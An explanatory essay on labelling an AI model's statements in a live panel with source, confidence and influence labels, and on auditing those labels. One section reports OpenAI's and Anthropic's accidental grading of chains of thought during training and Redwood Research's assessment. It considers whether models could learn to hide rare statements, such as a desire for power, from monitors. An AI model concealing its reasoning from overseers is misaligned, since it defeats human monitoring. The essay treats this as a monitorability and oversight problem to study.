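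*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared group-level and individual-level AI facilitation with 414 participants. Groups with individual-level facilitation knew less about the best option's strengths but were better at turning what they knew into the right decision. Labels also add information, so their designers need to consider whether people can use that information to make better decisions.

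In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants who discussed ethical questions with several AI agents complained that they heard the agents' opinions but not the reasoning behind them. They wanted features that would help them tell the agents' voices apart and review each agent's reasoning.

People may credit an assistant with careful thought even without labels. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) reports that participants rated AI speakers as more human-like and more intelligent when they formed thoughts before speaking. Liu and colleagues' Inner Thoughts system keeps its unspoken thoughts internal, so the ratings reflect how the conversation felt rather than the quality of the reasoning.

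### How much the panel would have to read

The four labels in the panel example contain 18 words, and the reply they describe contains about 21. If people read four words a second, they would need 4.5 seconds to read the labels. The assistant would take about 8 seconds to speak the reply at 150 words a minute.

Suppose the assistant speaks 40 times in an evening and makes six statements each time. Labelling every statement with 18 words would put 4,320 words on the screen. At 240 words a minute, that is 18 minutes of reading while other people are talking. Labelling only one statement in ten, with eight words per label, would reduce the total to 192 words, or 48 seconds of reading.

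Judging a label takes longer than reading it. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study spent a median of 44 seconds on each question and were still mostly wrong, even though they had no conversation to follow. Live labels should therefore be ones people can act on without analysing them, such as "figure not in the briefing".

### Choosing what to show

Labelling only exceptions gives people less to read, which is a strong reason to do it. But people may assume that an unlabelled statement has been verified. A permanent line such as "checked for: sources, role" can reduce this risk by showing what the software looked for. The role applies to the whole speech, so its label can stay beside the assistant's name until the role changes.

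The choice between words and numbers is harder. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages, which seemed more exact. But some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, some took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, and others took it to mean how much of the answer came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Words such as "very confident" avoid false precision, but people also interpret these very differently.

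A track record seems better than either. "80%; similar claims were right 31 times out of 40 in rehearsal" is long, but it defines the number and gives people the observed accuracy, which Rechkemmer and Yin found very influential. If nobody can score claims of that kind, the builder should leave the percentage out.

If everyone can see the labels, anyone can challenge a mistake, and the moderator has no private information about the assistant. But a label such as "possibly influenced by a listener's opinion" could publicly embarrass the shop owner, and it might be wrong. No study seems to have compared public labels with labels that only a moderator sees. A sensible starting point would be to show source and role labels to everyone and influence labels to the moderator first, then give all participants the complete record afterwards. When an influence label appears, the moderator can ask an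 open question, such as "Would you propose the discount if no trader had objected?" The assistant's answer would need the same caution as the labels, because it would also be the assistant's own account of its reasoning.

Finally, the display should show who or what made each label. Palod and colleagues' helpfulness ratings suggest that people can't tell this from how convincing the text is. One or two words are enough, such as "search log", "assistant's account", "second model" or "activation reading". If there is a document to quote, the label should open to show the relevant line. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because an excerpt shows exactly which text supports the claim, and some said they wouldn't open a link when in a hurry.

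For the congestion-charge reply, the public screen might then show only "arguing in favour, at the moderator's request (transcript)". The moderator's screen might also show "discount possibly influenced by a listener's opinion (second model; right about 4 times in 10)".

### How labels change the conversation

Old labels left in the conversation history can influence the assistant's next reply, but nobody seems to have published a test of how much. Levy and colleagues' sprint example suggests that even minor text can matter, since removing one filler sentence changed what the model wrote next. A builder can measure the effect by generating the next reply in saved conversations several times with the old labels and several times without them.

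Removing old labels from the assistant's input solves only part of the problem, because people also mention the labels aloud. If the moderator says "You were only 40% sure of that", the transcript again contains the label's content. The software shouldn't delete a person's remark, so the log should record that a label prompted it.

Speakers may also change their behaviour. If the shop owner sees that her objection probably produced the discount, she may object more often. A supporter of the charge may demand that the assistant withdraw the offer. Either reaction changes how often opinions sway the assistant, and so how many of its influence labels are right. The organisers should hold some rehearsals with the labels on display, because an error rate measured without them may not apply once speakers can see them.

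If the organisers ask after each session which labels people found helpful, and keep the wording with the best scores, over time they will select for labels that people like, even if nobody trains the model on the ratings. In Palod and colleagues' study, the format people found most helpful was the one-sided argument, which was also the format with which they accepted wrong answers most often. Training the model on the ratings would also push it towards producing labels that people like.

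### When training graded the reasoning by accident

Developers can apply this pressure by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, the models grading the outputs also had access to the chains of thought. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure, describes and assesses OpenAI's findings in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system that scans training runs for this kind of grading. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

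OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the chains of thought made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought and found that various amounts of this training weren't enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of those experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

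Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, and its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. But the training involves so many attempts that the model might still learn to stop mentioning this desire, and the average monitorability score wouldn't show it. The reviewer considers it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the accident taught these models to suppress such statements. The review also points out that training on outputs alone can change the chain of thought, and that this may well matter more than such a small amount of accidental grading.

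Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

A panel's organisers can't undo a developer's training, but they can watch for the loss of rare labels. The label "gave way to a listener" might appear only a few times in an evening, so if ratings or training gradually eliminated it, the average accuracy of all labels would hardly change. The organisers should therefore track each type of label separately, including how often it appears. Anyone who rates the assistant's replies should do so without seeing the labels, and those ratings shouldn't influence how the assistant writes labels. OpenAI's confession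 training similarly separates the reward for answers from the reward for confessions.

### A check that continues after launch

An audit before the event can't cover what happens once people react to the labels. The organisers can add a smaller check after every session:

1. Log every label, the statement it describes, who or what produced it, who could see it, and the version of the model. The log also needs the unlabelled statements and the assistant's exact input before each reply, because reruns are impossible without it. Panel members should know that the organisers are keeping this record.

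2. After the session, draw a random sample from each type of label, and another from the statements without labels to find missed influences. Someone can compare source labels with the search log and the transcript. Influence labels need reruns that start from the conversation as it stood before the label appeared. With 20 replies to the original version and 20 to the version without the listener's opinion, testing 30 labels takes 1,200 replies. Someone who didn't build the labels should decide the unclear cases.

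3. Publish corrections where the original audience will see them. "The label 'not looked up' was correct, but the 15% figure came from the organisers' briefing" is more useful than a general notice that labels may contain errors.

4. Withdraw a type of label if its error rate passes a limit that the organisers set before the first session. If they tolerate errors in 10% of source labels, they could withdraw the type when at least 7 of 30 sampled labels are wrong. That would happen by bad luck less than 3% of the time at a true error rate of 10%, and about 84% of the time at a true rate of 30%.

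The error limit for withdrawing a label has to match the accuracy given on the label. "Possibly influenced, right about 4 times in 10" will be wrong more often than not, so the organisers should withdraw it only if it's right much less often than that. If a type of label appears only twice in a session, the organisers need several sessions to judge its accuracy, and should mark it on screen as experimental until then. When they withdraw a label, they should show on screen that it's no longer available, so that nobody takes its absence to mean there's no problem.

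Public examples of repeated checks are rare. OpenAI has committed to reporting monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It has also added results for earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Outsiders can follow these results from model to model, but there is only one measurement per model, and none comes from conversations like the panel's. OpenAI's discovery of the accidental grading is a more practical precedent, because the company found it by running a new check on old training runs. Organisers who keep complete logs can likewise recheck old labels whenever they have a better test.
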